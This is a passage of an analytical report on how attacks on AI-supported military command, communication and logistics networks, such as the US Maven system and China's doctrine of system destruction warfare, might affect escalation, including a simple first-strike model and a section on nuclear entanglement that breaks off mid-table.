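# Attacks on the command, communication and logistics networks of AI-enabled militaries, and their effect on escalation

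## How AI-supported command networks work, and what escalation means

A command network is the people, computers and links through which a military gathers information, makes decisions and gives orders. Over the past decade, software in these networks has taken over work that staff officers used to do by hand. Machine learning sorts images from drones and satellites, proposes targets and plans, and helps to direct supplies. People still make some or all of the decisions. AI-supported command is fast, but it depends on a steady flow of data, so an enemy who cuts off that data stops much of the force. Jensen and Strohmeyer write in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that China intends to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, long-range strikes and electronic warfare, which is the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's radars, navigation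 and communications. Strategists disagree about whether such attacks would keep a war limited or make it spread.

The American network is the best documented. The Pentagon's plan for joining its sensors, headquarters and weapons, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), dates from 2019. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes CJADC2 as a concept that many separate programmes are supposed to follow rather than a system that anyone can buy. The early slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, which a senior Air Force official told GAO most people now regard as unrealistic. A requirements document of October 2024 replaced it with twelve functions, including tracking targets over time, choosing between courses of action, managing rules of engagement (the rules on what force a unit may use) and sharing data with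 allies. GAO found no framework for judging which spending served these functions, and still listed all three of its recommendations as open in early 2026.

Most soldiers encounter CJADC2 through the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that grew out of a 2017 project for finding objects in drone video. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported from the DefenseTalks conference that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A senior Pentagon official there credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

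### From sensor to resupply

Suppose that a drone films a missile launcher under some trees. Nobody may be watching the footage, because sensors collect more images than people can review. For a commercial comparison, one analyst in 2022 would have needed 85 years to look through a single day's images from Maxar's satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Computer-vision models therefore search the images first. They draw a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If the sensor fails, nobody further along the network learns that the launcher is there. The experts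 consulted for Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) included the blinding of sensors in their short list of likely attacks on military AI.

The detection then has to travel by radio, satellite or cable. AI does less at this stage than at others, but software aboard the drone can filter the video and send only the relevant part, and signal-processing algorithms can suggest ways around jamming. When a link fails, the report still exists on the drone, but nobody with authority can read it. The map at headquarters continues to show old positions. This is arguably more dangerous than a blank map, because launchers may no longer be where the map shows them.

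At the computing centre, Maven combines the detection with data from other sources. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. All this requires computers cleared to handle classified data, and the Pentagon is short of them. Harper quotes a senior official who wants government-owned data centres, some in the main theatres of war, and computers in containers near the front.

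Without the computing centre, staffs fall back on what GAO calls the "swivel chair" method, in which analysts read from one screen and type the result into another system. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, has said that when staffs worked this way, gathering the data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysis. Losing the centre now would do more harm than a return to old methods alone, because staffs may also be smaller. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people with Maven matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had drawn on more than 2,000. A force that had cut its staff in that proportion could not replace them as soon as the servers stopped. Interruptions can also have causes other than enemy action. One company, Anthropic, had supplied Maven's language models until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon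 to order its suppliers to remove them, and the department's technology chief admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor.

The next step is deciding how to strike the target. In the Pentagon's public demonstration, a user clicks on the detection and Maven proposes ways to strike it, comparing the available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of the video were wrong to conclude that AI was running the war in the Middle East (*DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). AI's share in such decisions is growing, however. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched an "Agent Network" for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

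When a commander dies or loses contact, the units below lose the channel that carries both permission to fire and orders to hold fire. They can then wait, or they can act on pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance for lower commanders or machines to use force without a further order. Western armies have long trained for a mild version of this called mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose the method. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, recommends using AI in ways that build on mission command.

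The weapon may also carry AI. Kunertova describes drones that navigate without satellite navigation systems by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. After the strike, sensors scan the target again and Maven displays the result. A failure at this stage can cause a miss or leave a hit undetected. If a hit goes undetected, headquarters may strike the same place twice or continue to fear a launcher it has already destroyed.

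Finally, logistics staff have to replace the missiles that are fired. In one Pentagon experiment, GAO found, engineers joined two large data systems so that planners could see a proposed operation's supply problems while still drafting it. Previously, planners had collected figures separately from operations and logistics staff and merged them in slides. Logistics is still the weak part of the network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference Harper covered that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at tracing supplies back to procurement, and the Iran war exposed the lack of a 90-day picture of munitions. If the military lost its supply data, few people would notice on the first day, but some weeks later commanders would be planning with missiles they did not have or hoarding ones they could have used.

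How much damage any of these failures does depends on graceful degradation, a network's ability to lose parts and keep working at a reduced level. The American military is consolidating some systems while building others separately. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, by Stanley's count, which makes work faster but leaves fewer fallbacks. Since October 2026, authorised Marines at every level of command have been able to get Maven accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), so more of the force depends on one platform. Meanwhile, the Army is expanding its own network, NGC2, under a contract with the weapons maker Anduril worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). GAO's complaint that the services build in isolation is fair on grounds of cost, but an enemy would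 find it harder to knock out several badly connected networks in one night than a single good one.

### Means and effects of attack

An attacker can attack a command network in three ways. Cyber operations interfere with software and data, while electronic warfare interferes with signals. Kinetic attacks use physical force, such as a missile strike or an anchor dragged across a cable, to break equipment or kill people. The three differ roughly as follows.

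| Means | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Long preparation, then a quick effect | Often good, if clean copies of the data survive | Low; it can look like a fault | Hard in real time |
| Electronic | Immediate, within the transmitter's range and power | High; it ends with the transmission | High for users who lose a signal, lower for subtle deception | Moderate; transmissions reveal a position, though not always an owner |
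| Kinetic | Minutes to hours once forces are in place | Low; only repair or replacement helps | High | Usually easy for missiles, hard for sabotage |

Exceptions are common. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, a maritime intelligence firm counted 1,100 cases of GPS interference in the Gulf. Nobody had yet established who was responsible when Williams (2026) described them in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*. Cyber operations stay hidden only as long as the attacker wants. After the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, President Trump publicly took credit for the blackout in Caracas.

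An attack's effect on the network is separate from the means used. Cutting a link leaves both ends intact but out of contact. Destroying a node, such as a headquarters or a data centre, removes people and machines, and takes far longer to repair than a cut link. Corrupting data leaves everything running but makes the output false. Each means can produce more than one of these effects. For example, a bomb on a relay station cuts a link, and a deceptive radio signal corrupts data without access to a computer.

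Corruption deserves more attention than it would have twenty years ago. Kunertova argues that military AI brings no new kind of vulnerability, only larger consequences once commanders depend on it. That seems right as far as it goes, but the consequences are also unusual. A staff that discovers one false detection has reason to doubt thousands of others, and that doubt alone can lead it to stop using the whole system. Under time pressure, people may instead keep relying on outputs that an enemy has compromised. Complex systems also fail on their own in ways that are hard to distinguish from interference, so a government can mistake a software fault for an attack.

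Kunertova also ran a workshop in which policy experts considered responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-guided drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, and little on whether AI is involved. The workshop is a useful record of how Western experts think about their own side's options, but it is weaker evidence of how a government would perceive the loss of its own communications, because no participant played a government in that position.

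### What escalation means

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Morgan et al., 2008), defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, more bombing of the same sort need not be escalation, and one side may see its own act as routine while the other sees it as escalation. Thresholds are subjective, and some form only when the event happens. According to the study, American analysts could not say with certainty how their own government would react to the destruction of its satellites.

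A study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) distinguishes two kinds of escalation. Vertical escalation is the use of more violent methods, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War. Horizontal escalation is the spread of a conflict to new countries or kinds of target, which Iraq attempted in 1991 by firing missiles at Israel, which was not a party to the war over Kuwait.

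Escalation can also be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Deliberate escalation is meant to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. In the First World War, for example, Germany used unrestricted submarine warfare to break a stalemate, which helped bring the United States into the war. Inadvertent escalation happens when an actor does not foresee how an intended act will affect the other side. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target only because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. Accidental escalation begins with a mistake or a failure of discipline, such as a crew bombing the wrong building or straying over a border. Accidental use is a narrower term for the use of a weapon that no authorised person chose to use. It does not cover bombing the wrong building, because the crew intended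 to drop a bomb.

Escalation stability is the degree to which a conflict stays at its current level of violence and scope when disturbed. Losing a command network is a large disturbance that acts on all three paths at once.

### Two expectations

One view is that an enemy cannot escalate once its network is disabled, because finding new targets, passing orders, timing salvos and bringing up more missiles all depend on that network. An attacker who breaks the network early would therefore shorten the war and limit the damage. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in these terms after the first strikes on Iran, crediting cyber and space forces with "disrupting and degrading and blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate, and respond".

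The other expectation is that the attack makes the war worse, through any of three independent mechanisms. First, a state that expects to lose its network has a reason to fire while it still can. This first-strike incentive, the advantage a side expects from attacking first instead of waiting to be attacked, can cause escalation before the network is attacked. Morgan and colleagues saw an example in American dependence on satellites, which were valuable and largely undefended, and so a tempting target. Second, leaders who can no longer see what is happening may mistake a limited attack for the start of an unlimited one. This danger is greatest where the same sensors serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a condition known as entanglement. Third, a government may lose control of its own units. *Dangerous Thresholds* treats effective command and control as one of the main protections against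 accidental escalation, and an attack on the network removes that protection.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the permission and information needed to fire are held centrally or by the units that do the firing. A missile crew that needs a code, a target and an order from the capital cannot fire once its communications are cut, which fits the first expectation. If the crew already has loaded launchers, a list of targets and standing permission to fire, cutting its communications only prevents commanders from telling it to stop. Militaries that expect attacks on their networks have good reason to move towards the second arrangement, so successful attacks in one war may weaken the case for them in the next. Both expectations can hold in the same war, if a military fires an early salvo because it fears losing its network and can manage only a weak one after losing it.

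Different evidence would support each explanation. If fire decreases while plenty of launchers survive, and recovers when communications do, the damaged network was limiting it. If strikes surge just before an expected attack, the incentive to fire early was driving them. Loss of restraint would show in units that hit targets their government had not chosen, or that kept shooting after a ceasefire while units still in contact stopped. Misreading is the hardest to establish because it requires a record of what leaders believed at the time.

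An attacker seldom disables a network without attacking anything else. A decapitation campaign, which aims to kill leaders or cut them off from their forces, changes the enemy's motives and capacities at the same time, so the effect of losing the network is hard to isolate. Suppose that a country fires 100 missiles on the first day of a war, loses its headquarters and main cables that night, and fires 20 on the third day. The orders may not have got through. But bombs may have destroyed the launchers, the crews may have been hiding, or the surviving leaders may have been saving missiles, and in those cases the loss of communications did not prevent any launches. Suppose next that one of the 20 missiles hits a port in a neutral country. A crew without orders may have picked the target, or it may have followed a plan that its commander, now dead, had approved months before. A surviving commander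 may also have ordered the strike to avenge the dead one, which would be deliberate escalation and not a result of damage to the network.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Caine called the operation against Iran's communications "highly classified", and Iran imposed its own internet blackout, which, Williams points out, makes it hard to tell the government's disruptions from the attackers'. The clearest tests are cases where jamming or a cut-off satellite service stops a force from communicating but leaves its leaders and launchers unharmed. But these are also the mildest and most reversible attacks, and a military that expects its signal back within hours has less reason to panic than one whose headquarters has been struck.

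## Chinese and American doctrines for disabling an enemy's command network

China and the United States each plan to disable the other's command network early in a war. Officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) took much of the idea from American campaigns. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999, coalitions led by the United States won without annihilating the enemy's army, and Yugoslav forces were still fairly intact when Belgrade gave in. The officers concluded that an army is of little use once its parts can no longer work together, and they named the resulting doctrine system destruction warfare. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND report, reconstructs the doctrine from Chinese textbooks, military newspapers, journals and defence white papers.

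During the Kosovo war, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Beijing at first believed the attack was deliberate. Some Chinese officers still do, according to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a study for HCSS. The bombing pushed Chinese leaders to speed up work on weapons aimed at American weaknesses. Over the following decades, the PLA prioritized cyber and electronic warfare because American forces depend on the networks they fight through.

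### System destruction warfare

Chinese military writers describe modern war as a clash between two "operational systems" instead of two armies. An operational system is the whole force that one side assembles for a campaign, and most of the writers Engstrom read divide it into five parts:

- The command system consists of the commanders, their headquarters and the information systems they use.
- The firepower strike system consists of the aircraft, missiles, ships, ground units and space weapons that do the damage.
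- The information confrontation system attacks enemy networks and defends China's own.
- The reconnaissance intelligence system collects information on the ground, at sea, in the air and from space.
- The support system provides supplies, equipment and communications.

Some writers divide the system into four parts and others into seven, but the parts cover the same functions. In 2018 Engstrom found that the PLA would assemble most of the system only when a war seemed near. An enemy who saw this could conclude that an attack was coming, even if Beijing only meant to be ready. Since 2016 the PLA has kept permanent joint command centres, which Kania says it modelled on its wartime needs, so it should now have less to assemble at the last minute.

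Chinese textbooks teach that a well-connected system is worth more than the sum of its parts (1 + 1 > 2), while one with a badly damaged part is worth less (1 + 1 < 2). Planners therefore look for the parts whose loss would weaken the enemy most. Engstrom lists four types of target, roughly in order of importance, though PLA writers still argue about the order.

The top target is the flow of information. Chinese planners want to cut the main data links and network sites, above all those that feed headquarters, so that each unit becomes "information isolated". The second target is what the textbooks call essential elements, which probably include capabilities such as command, reconnaissance and firepower. Chinese writers do not say what these elements are in an enemy's force, perhaps because every enemy is different or because the subject is sensitive. The third is the "operational architecture",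 which seems to mean the physical sites behind those capabilities. Destroying it would take many accurate strikes over a wide area. The last is the timing of the cycle from finding a target to checking the result of the strike. If a strike destroys a missile battery just before its orders arrive, the enemy's headquarters has to notice the loss, find another battery and begin the cycle again.

The theory of victory is that an enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its system stops working. A force without a command network clearly has trouble running a coordinated campaign, but it is less obvious why its government would lose the will to continue. Iraq and Yugoslavia gave in to far stronger coalitions whose home territory they could barely threaten, and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States would still have submarines, bombers, allies and an industrial base after a successful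 Chinese attack on its networks in the Pacific. Japan expected the attack on Pearl Harbor to discourage Americans, but it made them more determined to fight.

Chinese planners also assume that their own system keeps working. Wuthnow spells out this condition in *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (updated in June 2026), his briefing for senior American enlisted leaders. Chinese writers do not often consider how the PLA should fight if its system is clearly inferior, though Engstrom found some advice to compensate with numbers and elite units.

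The order of operations matters most for escalation. In the 20th century an attacker needed control of the air before it could control the land or sea. PLA writers now put control of information first, with air and space next in at least one textbook. On this view, the attack on the enemy's network has to come at the start, and a side that loses this opening contest can expect to lose the later ones. Wuthnow's briefing traces this emphasis on the opening to 1993, when Chinese strategy moved from wars of attrition towards a decisive first battle, and from waiting for the first blow to deterring it by force. This doctrine would give Chinese leaders a reason not to wait once they thought war was likely, though it does not prove that China would start one.

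### What AI adds, and what China has fielded

The PLA calls the present form of war "informationized" and expects the next to be "intelligentized", with AI taking part in most military tasks, including command. The idea gained ground in 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player and Chinese officers began to debate what this meant for generals. By 2017 military AI was national policy. In 2021 the PLA adopted a core concept called multi-domain precision warfare. An article in War on the Rocks describes the concept as using a command and surveillance network to "rapidly identify key vulnerabilities in the U.S. operational system" and then combining forces to strike them.

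AI is supposed to solve the hardest problem in system destruction warfare, which is identifying which of thousands of links and sites the enemy could not do without. The answer changes as the enemy adapts, but software that combined satellite images, intercepted signals and other data could update it continuously. If this worked, a small early attack would look more likely to succeed. Leaders could be just as confident in software that only seemed to work, which is arguably worse.

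Wuthnow lists the weapons China has for such an attack: anti-ship ballistic missiles, land-attack cruise missiles, anti-satellite weapons, jammers and offensive cyber forces. China also reorganised its personnel in April 2024, creating a Cyberspace Force for network operations and an Information Support Force to run the PLA's own networks. Both are directly under the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Wuthnow judges that the ideas, organisation and technology are "already in place", although many of the weapons would be much less effective far from the Chinese mainland.

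China's own command network has also improved. In 2018 Engstrom described much of it as aspiration. China had no early-warning satellites like the American ones, it was unclear whether its communications could connect all the parts of an operational system, and the PLA itself said it had not finished mechanising its forces. Kania's assessment seven years later is much more favourable. She describes underground fibre-optic cables backed up by satellites and short-wave radio, and thinks the PLA's network has more redundancy built in than the American and NATO systems the PLA studied.

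The evidence for AI in Chinese command is weaker than for the American Maven system, which has been used in a war, since much of it comes from laboratories and trade fairs. The National University of Defense Technology built a series of war-gaming programs called War Skull, and the PLA has reportedly moved such systems towards operational use. At the 2018 Zhuhai airshow, the state electronics company CETC displayed a mission system that it said could learn by itself, and in 2024 one of its institutes showed a joint command system that was supposed to help commanders in several domains at once. Chinese researchers have also proposed command systems made up of several language-model agents. Kania thinks that development almost certainly goes further than what is on display. That is likely, but companies at airshows are trying to sell their products, and PLA war-gaming experts admit that a real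 battlefield is far more complex than their games. RAND said in an older paper that China's ability to carry out its innovative doctrine would depend largely on how far the PLA managed to apply big data and AI.

Chinese leaders also doubt their officers, and since 2015 they have complained of the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. The PLA responded with more realistic exercises against specialised opposing units and more teaching about new technology. Kania sees real progress, though the PLA says it has not fully solved the problem. Wuthnow is more sceptical, citing corruption, micromanagement from the centre and units that have to decide by consensus. He estimates that soldiers spend 20 to 25 percent of their time on political instruction. Officers with these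 habits might welcome instructions from software, but they would struggle to carry on without it.

### American plans to blind China

By the late 2000s China had enough accurate missiles to threaten American bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific. In 2009 the US Air Force and Navy began developing a joint response, AirSea Battle. The best-known version came in 2010 from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. In that version, American forces would first withstand a Chinese attack, then start a "blinding campaign" against the sensors, satellites and command links that China needs to aim its missiles, and go on to attack the missile forces themselves. The Pentagon's own summary, published in 2013, was more guarded, but it also began with disrupting the enemy's command and reconnaissance, followed by destroying its launchers and shooting down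 its missiles in flight.

Many of these targets are on the Chinese mainland, and people disagreed about whether the United States should strike them. In 2012, T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, proposed an alternative called Offshore Control, in which the United States would blockade China from a distance and leave its territory alone. Critics of the strikes, including Hammes, argued that Chinese leaders might mistake them for an attack on the regime or its nuclear forces, and that nobody had explained how such a war would end. Supporters of the strikes replied that promising not to attack the mainland would give China a safe place from which to fire at American ships and allied cities, and that a blockade could take too long to save Taiwan.

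Both objections are serious, and neither side really answered the other. A blockade might well keep the war smaller but lose what it was fought over. The 2010 version of AirSea Battle assumed that nuclear deterrence would hold between the two countries, so it left out the danger its critics cared about most. In 2015 the Pentagon renamed the concept the Joint Concept for Access and Maneuver in the Global Commons. The public argument died down, but the Pentagon never ruled out strikes on the Chinese mainland.

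The current American term is counter-C5ISRT, where C5ISRT stands for command, control, computers, communications, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. The US Navy has treated the task as a priority since the early 2020s. It aims to stop China from finding a ship, tracking it and guiding a missile to it. Disrupting any one of these steps is enough, so a fleet can jam a radar, use decoys against a satellite or keep radio silence instead of bombing a command post. These methods are easier to reverse and kill fewer people, which should make them less escalatory. But the US Space Force's 2025 planning framework includes attacks on satellites and strikes on ground sites as well as interference with satellite links. A Chinese commander who lost sensor data would not know whether the Americans intended to stop at jamming.

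American planners also have to prepare for attacks on their own networks. In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), former Pentagon strategist Chris Dougherty expected China and Russia to degrade American information and disrupt American command. He thought the Pentagon was unlikely to regain the lopsided advantage it had over Iraq in 1991. He therefore wanted it to give up on information dominance and seek "degradation dominance", the ability to fight better than the enemy when both sides' networks are damaged.

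Dougherty wanted American forces to train with bad information and broken links, to connect units directly to one another, and to accept "good enough" targeting against less valuable targets. An enemy has less to gain from attacking the network of a force that can do this. The CNAS recommendations also include policies and demonstrated capabilities to "proportionally attack" sensitive Chinese and Russian command systems. The threat of retaliation in kind may deter an attack, but it also shows the other side what it stands to lose if it waits. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as proportional, and thresholds in this area are subjective and mostly untested.

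Five years later, *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) gave the Pentagon the same advice, arguing that American forces should presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Daniels adds that the forces need both AI suited to such conditions and users who have learned when to trust it. The rapid spread of Maven is in tension with this advice, because Maven works best with a good connection to a great deal of data.

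### The capability/vulnerability paradox

In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described the underlying problem, which is that a new technology can make a military much stronger while giving its enemies a better target. She argued that this creates instability when the military depends on the new capability and its enemies can exploit the weakness that comes with it. She thought that more centralisation and a greater need for data could push computing in this direction.

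In a 2016 essay for CNAS, Schneider wrote that a digitally dependent military could face a choice between absorbing a debilitating first strike and striking first while its digital systems still worked. The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* distinguishes digitally dependent states from digitally enabled ones, which keep paper or analogue methods in reserve. By that standard, a targeting cell that let most of its staff go when it adopted Maven is closer to dependence than one that kept them.

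This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much the fallback matters. Suppose two forces, A and B, each have a strength of 100 with their networks running and 40 without them. A first strike disables the other side's network with probability 0.7 and otherwise has no effect. Peace is worth 0.5 to each side. War is worth a side's strength divided by the combined strength of both, minus 0.3 for the losses it suffers.

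If A strikes first and the strike works, its share is 100/140, or about 0.71. If the strike fails, its share is 0.5. On average A gets

0.7 × 0.714 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65,

which leaves 0.35 after the cost of the war. Peace is worth more than that, so A would not attack if it felt sure that B would not. If A waits and B strikes first, A's average share is 0.35, which leaves only 0.05.

Let *p* be the chance that B will attack. Waiting is then worth 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.05*p*, or 0.5 − 0.45*p*. Striking first is worth 0.35, so it is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. Just above that threshold, A would be starting a war it does not want, even though it thinks B probably will not attack.

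The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Case (same for both sides) | Strength with network | Strength without network | Chance that a first strike works | Striking first pays if the chance of being attacked exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 0.7 | 33% |
| Strong fallback | 100 | 80 | 0.7 | 77% |
| Better network, same fallback | 150 | 40 | 0.7 | 19% |
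| Network harder to disable | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 56% |

The third row illustrates Schneider's paradox. Suppose that AI makes both forces 50 percent stronger while their networks work but does not help them when the networks fail. Each side then does better by attacking first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 19 percent. The threshold falls because AI adds strength only while the networks work. If AI had also raised the fallback by 50 percent, from 40 to 60, the threshold would have stayed at 33 percent.

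If A raises its fallback to 80 while B's stays at 40, A's threshold rises from 33 to 44 percent because A has less to fear from waiting. B's rises further, to 58 percent, because a strike on A now achieves less. So a country that invests in fallbacks such as paper maps and spare radios can reduce its rival's temptation to attack without any agreement, and it benefits even if the rival does nothing in return.

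The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but in a crisis A's estimate depends on what A thinks B believes about A, and preparations by either side could raise both estimates. It also assumes that a first strike always forestalls the other side's attack and that the war is equally damaging however it starts, and it leaves out nuclear weapons. There is no clear historical case of a government starting a war to save its digital network, so the paradox explains an incentive but does not predict how often leaders will act on it. Leaders may also refuse to start a war on a one-in-three suspicion, even if the calculation favors striking first.

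AI could also help defenders more than attackers. In their RAND study, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help programmers remove flaws from software before anyone uses it, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. This would reduce the advantage attackers have now, when they need to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code. The exception is the AI that guards the network, because an enemy who took control of it could gain access to everything else.

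### Who decides when the links are down

Fallback strength also depends on who may make decisions once a unit has lost contact. Burdette and colleagues do not expect AI to settle the old dispute between central and local command, either by letting one very capable headquarters direct everything or by letting swarms of machines run themselves. According to ScienceBlog's summary of their argument, command is limited more by information than by thinking power. A forward unit and its headquarters each know things the other does not. AI makes both better at using what they know, but it cannot analyse information it does not have, so mission command remains the sensible compromise.

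The same study offers an alternative to blinding the enemy. AI could manage decoys, false radio traffic and the timing of troop movements so that the enemy's sensors keep working but detect too much that looks real. The researchers call such software "fog of war machines". It should succeed fairly often, because combining reports from many sensors is a type of problem that no known method can always solve quickly. This approach is attractive for limiting escalation because hiding a fleet behind decoys doesn't require bombing a command post, though an enemy that no longer trusts its sensors may still act rashly.

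Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that China's plans make large central staffs vulnerable, and they want smaller ones in which AI agents cut decision time from days to minutes. Small staffs are harder to find and easier to replace, so dispersing headquarters into them could lower the chance that a first strike works. But with so few people, the fallback would be weaker if the AI agents failed.

American officers tend to assume they would handle lost communications better than the Chinese. Dougherty's "degradation dominance" relies on this assumption, because he doubted that China's centralised command could cope with the chaos. A writer in War on the Rocks similarly argues that American units which delegate decisions will act faster than Chinese planners expect. However, at a CNAS event, *Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control*, Dougherty called mission command the American ideal but said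 many people would agree that "we haven't actually practiced what we preach" in 20 years of combat.

China's military command may not stay centralised. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a RAND study of Chinese military writings from October 2025. Some PLA researchers want mission command because they expect new technology and large volumes of data to overload top commanders. The party's wish for political control favours centralisation. The study considers three possible outcomes, and each would change what an American attack on the Chinese command network could achieve.

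In the first, Beijing comes to trust its officers and adopts mission command fully. The PLA would decide faster and adapt better. It would also have "greater resilience in the face of degraded C4ISR" (roughly, the network of command, communications and surveillance), according to the study quoted in Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). The traditional American tactic of attacking an enemy's command would then work less well. In the calculation above, China's fallback would be stronger and the United States would gain less by striking first. But Chinese leaders might also feel bolder about using force, which the calculation leaves out.

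In the second, senior leaders embrace mission command, but the officers below them do not trust their own subordinates. Units experiment inconsistently, and senior commanders use "skip-echelon command", bypassing the officers in between to give orders directly to lower units. Some units would perform well, but others would exceed their authority and behave more aggressively in a crisis than Beijing wanted. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues warn that the United States could face more unexpected crises as a result.

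In the third case, the party keeps command centralised. Decisions would be slower and worse, which could weaken the will to fight. An American attack on the command network would have its greatest effect in this case, so the United States would also be most tempted to attack early.

The second outcome looks the most dangerous for inadvertent escalation, and it is close to the researchers' prediction that adoption will be "uneven and incomplete". Larry Wortzel is more doubtful about mission command, arguing in a 2024 paper for the Association of the United States Army that the PLA's structure rules it out. Kania sees a more flexible practice, with central control of strategy and joint operations but some room for initiative on the front line. *China's Command Revolution*, a dissertation on the reforms, likewise finds that Chinese leaders adjust the style of command to the domain and level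 of war, weighing political control against autonomy. If they can do this deliberately, the result may be less erratic than the second outcome suggests. However, most of this evidence comes from the PLA's writings and training, and nobody has seen how its units behave when they are cut off under fire. Iran, which decentralised its command before the 2026 war, provides a real case, though its military is very different.

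Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues advise Washington to keep crisis communication channels open with Chinese military leaders as a safeguard against unauthorised acts by Chinese units. A call helps only if the leaders in Beijing can then reach the unit concerned, which they would have to do over the command network that American plans aim to disable.

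## Strikes on command systems that also serve nuclear forces

A state's nuclear command system, or NC3, consists of the warning sensors, command posts and communication links through which it controls its nuclear weapons. In a war with China, American forces would try to disable a command network that may also carry orders to China's nuclear missiles. The United States has a similar weakness, because the satellites that would warn it of a nuclear attack also help its forces shoot down conventional missiles. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on targets that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, according to Acton, Li and Zhao's *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018).

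Nuclear and conventional forces can be entangled in several ways. Some weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, as China's DF-26 missile reportedly can. Some sensors have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. The Russian radars that watch for nuclear missiles, for example, also track objects in space, so an enemy might bomb them just to protect its satellites. In other cases, the two forces have separate equipment but keep it on the same base.

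### How a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use

The argument goes back to Posen's *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), which dealt with NATO's northern flank. The Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missile submarines on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway, along with attack submarines that could sink convoys crossing the Atlantic. The US Navy had good conventional reasons to hunt the attack submarines there, but this would also have endangered the missile submarines. Posen described nuclear use that arose this way as "the unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war". His definition of inadvertent escalation is narrower than the usual one because it covers only nuclear use.

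In his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen extended the argument to war on land and in the air. Bombing Soviet air defences, for example, would have helped NATO's aircraft in a conventional battle but also cleared a path for nuclear bombers. He attributed such escalation to the security dilemma, in which steps that a state takes for its own defence look to others like preparations for attack, as well as to the confusion of war and the preference of military organisations for offensive plans. In a theoretical paper, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), Johnson expects digital technology, including AI, to worsen these problems by leaving leaders less time and fewer ways to back down. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) found evidence of similar causes in Russia, and noted that NATO's enlargement had brought the alliance closer to the Kola Peninsula.

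Four things have to happen in turn, and each depends on an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One side attacks a conventional target that matters to the other's nuclear forces | Fear of nuclear war has not already put such targets off limits |
| The attack damages or endangers the nuclear forces | The two forces share sites, sensors or links, and have few spares |
| Leaders on the receiving side fear that they are losing the ability to retaliate | They doubt that enough weapons would survive, and cannot tell what the attacker intends |
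| They threaten or use nuclear weapons | They think that waiting is worse, and that limited use might stop the attack |

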